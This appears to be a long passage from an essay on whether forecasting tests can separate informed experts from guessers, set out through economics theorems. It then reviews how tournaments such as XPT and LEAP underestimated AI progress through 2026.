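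Olszewski and Sandroni prove this for verification contracts in general by using the minimax theorem, which they don't need for the falsification contract. They imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the data to pay Bob as little as possible. If the opponent had to reveal the odds first, Bob could announce those odds as his theory and earn what an informed expert would. Under certain conditions, the minimax theorem implies that a player who can randomise does just as well without seeing the opponent's strategy. Bob therefore has some way of choosing theories at random that gives him the same guarantee without knowing the odds. The theorem proves that this method exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

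Olszewski and Sandroni also consider the case where Bob can pay for research to become informed. Suppose Alice pays him whenever the data fall within a range to which his theory gave 95% probability. He can get arbitrarily close to a 95% chance of payment without doing any research. Because he judges his options by their worst case, even very cheap research isn't worth paying for. Rewarding predictions that come true may therefore not lead forecasters to study AI more closely.

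### A refutation contract that works

In a refutation contract, Alice pays at the start, and after that only Bob can pay her. The falsification contract is one of these and fails, but Olszewski and Sandroni prove that some others attract informed experts and deter uninformed ones.

The example uses Popper's swans. Each period, Alice and Bob see one swan, which may or may not be white. Alice uses Bob's theory to work out a number m such that, according to the theory, there is at most a 1% chance that the first m swans are all white and a later one is not. She pays Bob 2 cents immediately, and he owes her a dollar if this happens. If Bob's theory is that each swan independently has a 1% chance of not being white, m is 459, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%.

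An informed Bob expects to lose at most 1 of his 2 cents, so he accepts. An uninformed Bob can draw his theory at random, but each theory has some m, so some number is larger than the m of at least 98% of the theories he might draw. If that many white swans appear and then a black one, he almost certainly owes the dollar, and because he expects the worst, he refuses.

The contract asks an expert to name a number of white swans in a row. The number must be large enough that, at the start, he thinks it very unlikely that a run that long will occur and then end with a black swan. For AI, Alice might ask Bob to name a number of years such that he now sees at most a 1% chance that those years will pass without a given breakthrough and that it will then come. A theory that is a complete set of probabilities must imply an answer, but few AI forecasters have ever given one.

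Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge a serious practical weakness in the contract. The contract catches an uninformed Bob only if a long run of white swans ends. If the second swan is black, he keeps his 2 cents and Alice has learned nothing about him. An earlier contract by other economists relied on the continuum hypothesis, which standard mathematics can neither prove nor refute, so Alice might not have been able to tell whether Bob owed her anything. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test without that problem. An uninformed expert fails it on a set of histories that is large in a technical sense, but such a set can still be improbable.

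These tests also require Bob to give his whole theory in advance, including what he would forecast after events that may never happen. This matters because, according to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), if a test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts Bob actually made, and an informed expert is likely to pass it, then an uninformed expert who plans his forecasts carefully is likely to pass it too. Almost all public records of AI forecasts contain only outcomes and the forecasts actually made.

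### Calibration without knowledge

People who grade forecasters often check their calibration, and an uninformed expert can pass that test too. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) describes forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. An opponent who can work out each forecast beforehand wins by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise, so that all the low forecasts are too low and the others are too high. But if the forecaster can randomise, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

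One way to pass the test is to hedge between neighbouring probabilities. Suppose a forecaster uses only round figures such as 40% and 50%. She has said 40% ten times, and the event happened six times, two more than forecast. She has also said 50% ten times, and it happened three times, two fewer than forecast. Her total error is four. She now tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for her next forecast.

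| Next outcome | Total error if she says 40% | Total error if she says 50% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 2.6 + 2 = 4.6 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 4.05 |
| Event does not happen | 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 4.05 |

Her total error grows by only 0.05 on average, whatever the outcome, while her number of forecasts grows by one. When the two errors are unequal, she uses a biased coin. Over time her average error shrinks to a small remainder, even though she never needs to know what the event is. She can reduce that remainder by using steps finer than 10 percentage points.

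Adding more calibration tests, such as separate checks for weekdays and weekends or for forecasts made after a run of successes, doesn't solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of such checks in advance can pass all of them, even if the list is infinite.

Real forecasts also show that calibration is a poor sign of expertise. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) compares professional forecasts of US inflation with those of households. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals' forecasts contained more information about future inflation.

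### Forecasting by correcting old mistakes

In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer coined the name "defensive forecasting" for methods that choose each forecast to offset earlier errors. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) introduces these methods with a simple test that checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of events that happened.

Suppose a forecaster is forecasting each month whether a new model will take first place on some leaderboard. To pass the test, she keeps a running error, the number of times this has happened so far minus the sum of her forecasts. She starts with a forecast of 0%. After that, she forecasts 100% if the running error is above zero and 0% if it isn't.

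| Month | Forecast | Did it happen? | Running error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | 100% | No | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | No | 0 |
| 6 | 0% | No | 0 |

Her forecasts average 50%, and the event happened in half of the months, so she passes perfectly. But she was completely wrong in four of the six months, which gives her a Brier score of 0.67, far worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50%. She just repeated the previous month's outcome each time. With that method, the sum of her forecasts and the number of events differ by at most 1 after any number of months T, so the two averages differ by at most 1/T.

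Perdomo and Recht extend this method to harder tests, including forms of calibration. For each probability she might announce, the forecaster adds up her past errors, giving more weight to past forecasts close to that probability. She then announces a probability at which the weighted errors cancel out. If there is no such probability, she announces 100% when events have happened more often than she forecast and 0% when they have happened less often.

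A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass a test of numerical forecasts. If the test requires outcomes to fall below the forecast 80% of the time, she can name an absurdly high number four times out of five and an absurdly low one the fifth time, without looking at any data. The same trick would work for the 80% ranges in the AI Digest survey, where respondents could have given ranges from zero to infinity on most questions and impossible ranges on the rest. The survey also scored the forecasts in other ways, but the share of ranges that contained the outcome is little evidence of skill on its own.

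### Do good scores show understanding?

In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), Recht concludes from these results that successful prediction doesn't show understanding, though he accepts that someone who understands a system should be able to predict it to some extent. He thinks the usual metrics, including calibration and proper scoring rules, can all be "maximized without a 'world model'". A good forecaster finds similar past cases, calculates how often the event happened and adjusts a little for news. Recht thinks a computer program could do this without any knowledge of the subject.

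He is clearly right about calibration. His claim is harder to defend for proper scores, because a forecaster can't bring a Brier score down to zero just by keeping track of past forecasts and outcomes. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The whole difference comes from what Foster and Hart call refinement, the part of the Brier score that remains after subtracting calibration error. Refinement falls as a forecaster gets better at telling rainy days from dry ones, so it reflects what the forecaster knows. They conclude that graders should test experts by the Brier score, not by calibration alone.

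Recht could answer that a simple program would soon notice the alternating rain. It would, so a low Brier score can come from recognising a pattern rather than knowing why it rains. But some information isn't in the past outcomes. Suppose a series of AI questions looks like coin tosses to outsiders, while an engineer knows enough to pick the correct answer 90% of the time. If she gives each pick a 90% chance, her expected Brier score is 0.09. Without access to her knowledge or her forecasts, no outsider can expect to do better than 0.25.

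Outsiders can do better if they see her forecasts before making their own. Perdomo and Recht describe a method that combines the forecasts of several experts, giving more weight to those who have done well. With N experts and T questions, the method's average Brier score is at most ln(N)/(2T) worse than the best expert's. For ten experts and 100 questions, that is about 0.012. Someone who knows nothing about AI could therefore score almost as well as the best of ten experts by combining their forecasts this way.

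An outsider can even beat a better-informed expert who is badly calibrated. Foster and Hart's simplest method replaces each of her forecasts with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions she gave that forecast. If events to which she gave 70% have happened only 40% of the time, the outsider says 40% the next time she says 70%. If the pattern continues, his average squared error on those questions will be 0.09 lower than hers, although all his information comes from her.

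Recht's claim about proper scores therefore holds only relative to the information available to the forecaster. He and Perdomo make a similar point in their paper, writing that such forecasts are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to". If rivals submit sealed forecasts on the same questions, a consistently better Brier score is good evidence that the forecaster with that score has better information or uses it better. It is much weaker evidence of understanding, since the information might be a leaked release date.

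Changing the scoring rule doesn't make calibration a better sign of knowledge. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts calibrated by the usual squared measure are also calibrated by every other bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. Refinement rankings can change with the rule, so one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can score better than the other under the Brier score and worse under another proper rule. The paper also gives a good reason to value calibration, even though it doesn't show expertise. People who act on calibrated forecasts will not find afterwards that they should have responded to a given forecast in some other fixed way.

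### How a tester can do better

The most useful remedy is to test experts against each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed. The tester needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and can reach any desired confidence within a fixed time.

After each outcome, the tester updates the odds between the two experts using the probabilities they gave it. Suppose Ines correctly gives each of a series of events a 70% chance, while Oscar knows nothing and says 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of Ines by 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. After 36 questions, the odds would typically be about 20 to 1 in her favour. However Oscar chooses his forecasts, his chance of ever leading by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, by a standard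 result in probability. If he gives nearly the same forecasts as Ines, the test can't tell them apart, but then it hardly matters which of them the tester believes.

A rival makes a big difference because a tester with only one expert can't distinguish a process chosen at random from a single process that blends the possibilities. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether AI progress will be fast or slow. Forecasts that average the two may look reasonable on their own, but they will score worse than those of a rival who knows how the coin landed.

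Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose checking whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. In the example of alternating rain, the forecaster who always says 50% fails at once, because it rained every day that her rival said 100%. An expert who knows the true probabilities passes whatever the others do. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) warns that such comparisons work less well for decisions than for forecasts. If one adviser recommends delaying an AI model and the company follows the advice, nobody sees what would have happened if the company had released it. The test can also influence which decisions the advisers make.

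Falsification can also regain some of its power to separate experts from guessers if an expert can do research before committing himself. Suppose Alice asks a yes-or-no question and offers Bob $1 to rule out one answer, but charges him $4 if that answer turns out to be right. A guesser is wrong half the time and expects to lose $1. Someone who can spend 20 cents on research that points to the right answer 90% of the time expects to gain 40 cents, so only he accepts. In Olszewski and Sandroni's model, by contrast, an informed expert knows the odds but can't learn anything more about the outcome. Alice must also set the question herself, since otherwise Bob could rule out a sequence of outcomes so unlikely that no penalty would deter him.

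A tester can also demand more from a theory. *Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to stay sceptical of a general claim, such as "all swans are white", however much evidence supports it. If they must accept that a well-supported claim is probably true, a tester can catch the uninformed ones. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test in which the expert names a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes this test and an uninformed one can't manipulate it, but only if the theory is of a type that can be learned from data.

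Both rules could exclude good forecasters of AI. An expert may have sound reasons to think that a long trend in benchmark scores is about to break, and a rule that requires forecasters to accept the trend would exclude her even if she is right. A new training method can also change the pattern that forecasters have been learning from.

The economist Colin Stewart suggests a different concession. Most of the impossibility results assume that an informed expert must be able to pass the test, whatever the true process is. Stewart shows that testing is generally possible if the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small chance of failing a true expert. In the earlier example with a payment of $1 minus the squared error, Alice could charge a fee of 90 cents. The uninformed Bob would refuse, and so would an expert who knew that the question was a coin toss.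 An expert who knew that the chance of the event was at least 89%, or at most 11%, would accept. Turning away some experts seems reasonable if Alice has good grounds to think that many of her questions are predictable.

### How much of this applies to forecasts about AI

These theorems show what an uninformed expert could do, but there is no evidence that people who forecast AI choose their theories at random. Their opportunities to use such tricks also vary widely.

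| Where people forecast | Who chooses the questions | Results before the next forecast | Rivals on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | Organisers | Almost none | Yes |
| ForecastBench | Organisers and their software | Some, with new questions every two weeks | Yes, among AI systems in the same round |
| State of AI Report | The forecasters | Once a year | No |

Defensive forecasting is hard to use when feedback is slow, because it needs the result of one question to correct the next forecast. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave all their answers within a few weeks, and nearly all the questions resolved after a year, too late for respondents to offset any mistakes. The method would be more practical for an AI system that enters ForecastBench round after round, at least on questions that resolve quickly. Slow feedback doesn't prevent the trick with 1,024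 sequences, which needs no feedback.

It is hard for anyone to prove much with only a few questions. With ten visible experts and eleven questions, Perdomo and Recht's method guarantees only an average Brier score no more than about 0.10 worse than the best expert's, a margin too wide to be very useful. But an uninformed forecaster can also do well by luck, without a clever method. If Ines and Oscar answered eleven independent questions and Oscar said 50% to everything, he would have the better Brier score about 21% of the time. With 100 questions, his chance would be about 1%, or more if the answers were related.

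Who chooses the questions matters more. An organiser who asks for probabilities on a fixed list prevents forecasters from picking a single very unlikely story to rule out. People who publish their own predictions can do almost exactly what Bob does, without randomising. For example, someone who predicts that a company won't release its next model on 14 March has made a falsifiable claim with a clear deadline, and will almost certainly be right.

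The best protection against rewarding an ignorant forecaster is to compare forecasters on the same questions, provided they can't see one another's forecasts. Many forecasts about AI are public, as are market prices, so a newcomer can build a respectable record by copying them. Organisers can prevent this by collecting forecasts privately and revealing them all at once, but participants then can't learn from each other, which may make the forecasts less useful to everyone else.

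Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result also assumes that one of the two experts knows the true probabilities. Probably nobody knows them for AI several years ahead. A comparison can still show which of two forecasters has done better, which is useful if there are enough questions. However, both may be missing the same thing, and the comparison would not reveal it.

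## Whether tested forecasts expose and correct shared errors about AI

Scoring forecasts against events can reveal a mistake about AI that a whole field shares, but to correct it, forecasters have to notice the mistake and make better forecasts next time. Since 2021, tests have shown several times that most forecasters, including very good ones, underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Many of them noticed and revised their views, but usually by too little.

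### An early warning

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid people on the Hypermind platform to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the following years. By mid-2022, an AI system had solved 50.3% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, while the median forecast was 12.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, the best score was 67.5%, and the forecast was 57.1%. The forecasts were slightly too low for a test of recognising actions in videos and a few points too high for a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

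Hypermind's forecasters could see these results when they predicted the scores for 2023. Their new MATH forecast held up fairly well, but their MMLU forecast was again much too low. They had corrected their most embarrassing forecast but not whatever had made them expect slow progress in general.

### What 169 people expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease forecast dangers to humanity over the next century, along with many nearer events. The call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams would write explanations meant to change other people's minds.

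The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups could argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's summary of the arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

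The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts on the nearer questions and for explanations that helped others forecast better. Because nobody could score forecasts about 2050 or 2100 in time to award prizes, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for those questions, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

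| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were related, so it is safer to treat them as one large surprise about the pace of progress. The experts had considered that surprise about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

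Even so, the experts were not better forecasters overall. Across the 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, especially the experts, so the error about AI wasn't part of a general tendency to underestimate new technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

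Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the recent trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula.

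Combining forecasts removes individual errors much better than shared ones. Suppose a shared mistake makes everyone's estimate of a benchmark score 20 points too low, and each person's individual error adds or subtracts about 20 more. One person's typical error is then √(20² + 20²), or about 28 points. Averaging 100 people's estimates shrinks the individual part to about 2 points, but the typical error is still √(20² + 2²), or about 20 points.

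### Four months of discussion

Discussion did not bring the two groups closer together on the dangers of AI, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. According to Hadshar, who wrote up these forecasts with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 2.13% and 12%.

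Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side "materially moved" the other's views. They point out that this would be puzzling if participants had carefully weighed all the evidence. It makes more sense if people look for confirming evidence when they don't expect events to embarrass them soon. In support of this, those most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

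Some participants had more practical explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, and he didn't notice anyone with much expertise in machine learning. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalls often waiting more than a week for replies and no longer remembering the details well when they came. A commenter there notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have had unusually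 firm views.

During those four months, participants had one another's arguments but almost no results. The tournament therefore tested whether discussion can settle a disagreement, not whether people learn from a failed forecast, so it is not evidence that forecasters ignore their mistakes.

The institute came closer to the second test in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when it asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly didn't. By then at least one forecast already looked wrong. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Still, the follow-up was small, and someone can be surprised by the cost of a model without changing their mind about the risk of extinction.

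### Forecasting a Millennium Prize problem

The institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is better suited to showing whether forecasters learn, because it can return to earlier questions and compare the same people's answers. Every month for three years, LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a working paper on the first results, covers 339 experts.

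In August and September 2025, LEAP asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each one. Only one had been solved in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

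In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the equations can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) adds that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. By early December, people working with AI had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems.

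Few forecasters had expected this so soon. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem of this kind was about 2054. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year.

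| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | Median of December 2035 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 |

Some of these people were answering different questions. Metaculus required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the LEAP panel, explains that he took "solved" in LEAP's question to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030, about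 twice the panel's median.

On Mayland's reading, the question for 2027 will resolve to "no", because the Navier–Stokes solution can't be recognized before late 2028. His Brier score will then be an excellent 0.0004, while a panelist who overlooked the waiting period and correctly gave AI a 90% chance of solving a problem by 2027 will get a poor 0.81. Someone who thought AI was decades away from such mathematics will also score well, so a test like this can hide a shared error or even reward it.

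The waiting period may explain some of the low forecasts for 2027, but it can't explain the researchers' median of 2054. By summer 2026, AI systems had been finding proofs for open problems for months, so the 5% forecast from that summer is also hard to justify, unless those forecasters were thinking of the prize rules too.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared his and other people's forecasts with about 18 months of results. He had joined LEAP in August 2025, and some of his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

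| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

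Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030, so AI got close more than three years early. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did somewhat better. When the leaders of AI companies said something would happen within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

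Other forecasts in Todd's comparison turned out well. Like most forecasters, he had expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. His median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

### Did people notice, and did they improve?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI will matter by 2040 in LEAP's first survey, and repeated the question nine months later. Its scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The institute could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

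| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Months of rapid progress may have brought the groups closer when the XPT's discussions couldn't, though the two projects asked different questions and had different experts. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In 2022, superforecasters had been the more sceptical group on every AI test in the table.

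However, most individuals changed little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level.

Surveys of AI researchers also show a clear change in their forecasts. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes Katja Grace's 2016 survey of 352 researchers, whose median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061. The median was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues warn that a question's framing can move such dates by 10 to 15 years, so the exact year means little. The change between surveys is more informative because Grace's team kept the definition the same.

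Noticing the error did not reliably lead to good forecasts. The researchers who gave 2054 for a major mathematics problem did so a year after that 13-year shift. LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 also look too low. The median expert expected the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling about every seven months. METR's update during the survey had already raised the figure to 3.1 hours. Todd's forecast of 6 hours, which implies doubling about every four months from the same starting point, looks much better.

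A forecaster who expects her estimate to be higher next year should raise it now. If her estimates keep moving in the same direction year after year, each revision was probably too small, though this can also happen by chance. The dates forecast in surveys of AI researchers have moved mostly in one direction, and so have LEAP's estimates of AI's importance.

LEAP has corrected one error quickly, though it was in the Forecasting Research Institute's own reporting. The panel had forecast what percentage of its members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panelist could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose something other than "rapid". According to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised both its report and the post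 after outside readers objected. They could find the mistake because the institute had published the question's exact wording.

### Why the underestimate came back

One reason is that results arrive slowly. Nobody could give the XPT's 2022 forecasts about an Olympiad gold a final score until July 2025, the same summer that LEAP began collecting forecasts about much harder mathematics. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

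When results arrive, forecasters may not see them as relevant to the next question. Some LEAP panelists with high forecasts for the Millennium problems cited the Olympiad result as evidence of rapid progress. Panelists with low forecasts replied that gifted students solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a career on a Millennium problem without solving it. The distinction is sensible, and forecasters who draw it can admit they were wrong about school contests and still think that research needs a different kind of ability. Todd had similarly assumed that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

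Todd also blames two mistakes in how he read trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also underestimated how quickly steady proportional growth raises benchmark scores. A score that doubles every six months rises from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% over two years. Someone who sees only the first rise and expects another 2 points every six months will predict 10% at the end of that period. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. His account is an example of all three steps, though he is judging his own record.

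This explanation fits the XPT, where individuals failed to beat a formula that continued the trend. Nardo (2026) similarly argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI's abilities got them largely by taking such graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. But trends sometimes break, so forecasters still need a reason to trust a particular one. Someone who had continued the trends in climate technology that experts expected in 2022 would have been badly wrong.

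Distrust of AI companies probably contributed too. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP's more optimistic panelists often cited this, while the others generally ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One panelist quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was so high mainly because he gave a lot of weight to Hassabis's statement. A different company's AI solved the problem about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Forecasters have good reason to discount claims from people who are raising money, but they discounted this one too much.

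The median can also hide forecasters who are closer to the truth. LEAP's published median was a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2030, but a quarter of its experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Once forecasters have a record on AI questions, organisers could give more weight to those who have done well. But a few years of fast progress would give a good record to anyone who always expects it.

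Finally, forecasters may have been reasonable but unlucky. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. Suppose good forecasters gave rapid progress over a two-year period a 20% chance. If it happened, dozens of their forecasts would fail together, even though 20% might have been a sensible figure. This is a fair defence of the XPT forecasters in 2022, but it is less convincing for people forecasting in 2026. After seeing several years of fast progress, they should have considered it much more likely to continue, unless a fast pace doesn't tend to last, in which case they would have had to be unlucky several times.

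### Are these only the best-known failures?

Forecasts that underestimated AI are easy to find, but a list of them can't show how common that error is. A list of forecasts that overestimated AI would be just as easy to make. All four missed predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger expected too much of AI, but they were bold claims by famous people, not the typical views of large groups.

The XPT and LEAP are better evidence because their organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, but the institute still highlights the four most striking AI results. Forecasts on LEAP's questions about the physical world may err in the other direction. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland forecasts only 2.2%, because he expects regulation and manufacturing to slow their rollout.

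Forecasts for 2025 are the clearest counterexample. By January 2025, AI Digest's respondents had given a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of that year, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows was almost exactly right. Seven months later, Todd gave 32% for the end of 2026, and most of LEAP's panelists expected even less. Luck helped the AI Digest group on this question, but its forecast shows that forecasters didn't have to expect slow progress given the information available in early 2025.

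The error also seems to be mostly about technical ability. Nardo notes that most of the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Overall, most forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark scores, especially in mathematics, and AI companies' revenue would rise. That doesn't mean they are also underestimating how fast AI will affect employment, for example.

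### Evidence from outside AI

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019), in *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, asked whether taking part in a tournament makes people's political opinions less extreme. They proposed that people think more critically about their own side when they have to turn slogans into probabilities and know they will be scored. They reported that participants became more moderate in their own attitudes and in those they attributed to their opponents.

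That is encouraging for political debate, but moderation can't correct an error that both sides share. Suppose one person expects a benchmark score of 20% and another expects 60%. After a tournament they both say 40%, and the actual score is 94%. They have become more moderate, but their average hasn't changed, and the second person has become less accurate.

Markets on whether scientific findings will replicate are a closer comparison, because they test a belief that a whole field shares. In the Stockholm experiment mentioned earlier, Anna Dreber, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave psychologists $100 each to trade contracts on 41 published findings. Each contract paid $1 if another team repeated the study and got the same result. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market was right about 29 findings, or 71%. A survey of the traders beforehand was right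 about 58%. Predicting that every finding would fail would have been right about 61%, so the market was only modestly more accurate than that.

The market also exposed a shared error. Prices implied that 55% of the findings would replicate, but only 39% did. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran similar markets on economics experiments in 2016 and on social-science studies from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018.

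| Study | Findings tested | Average market forecast | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 41 | 55% | 39% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 75% | 61% |
| Social science, 2018 | 21 | 63% | 62% |

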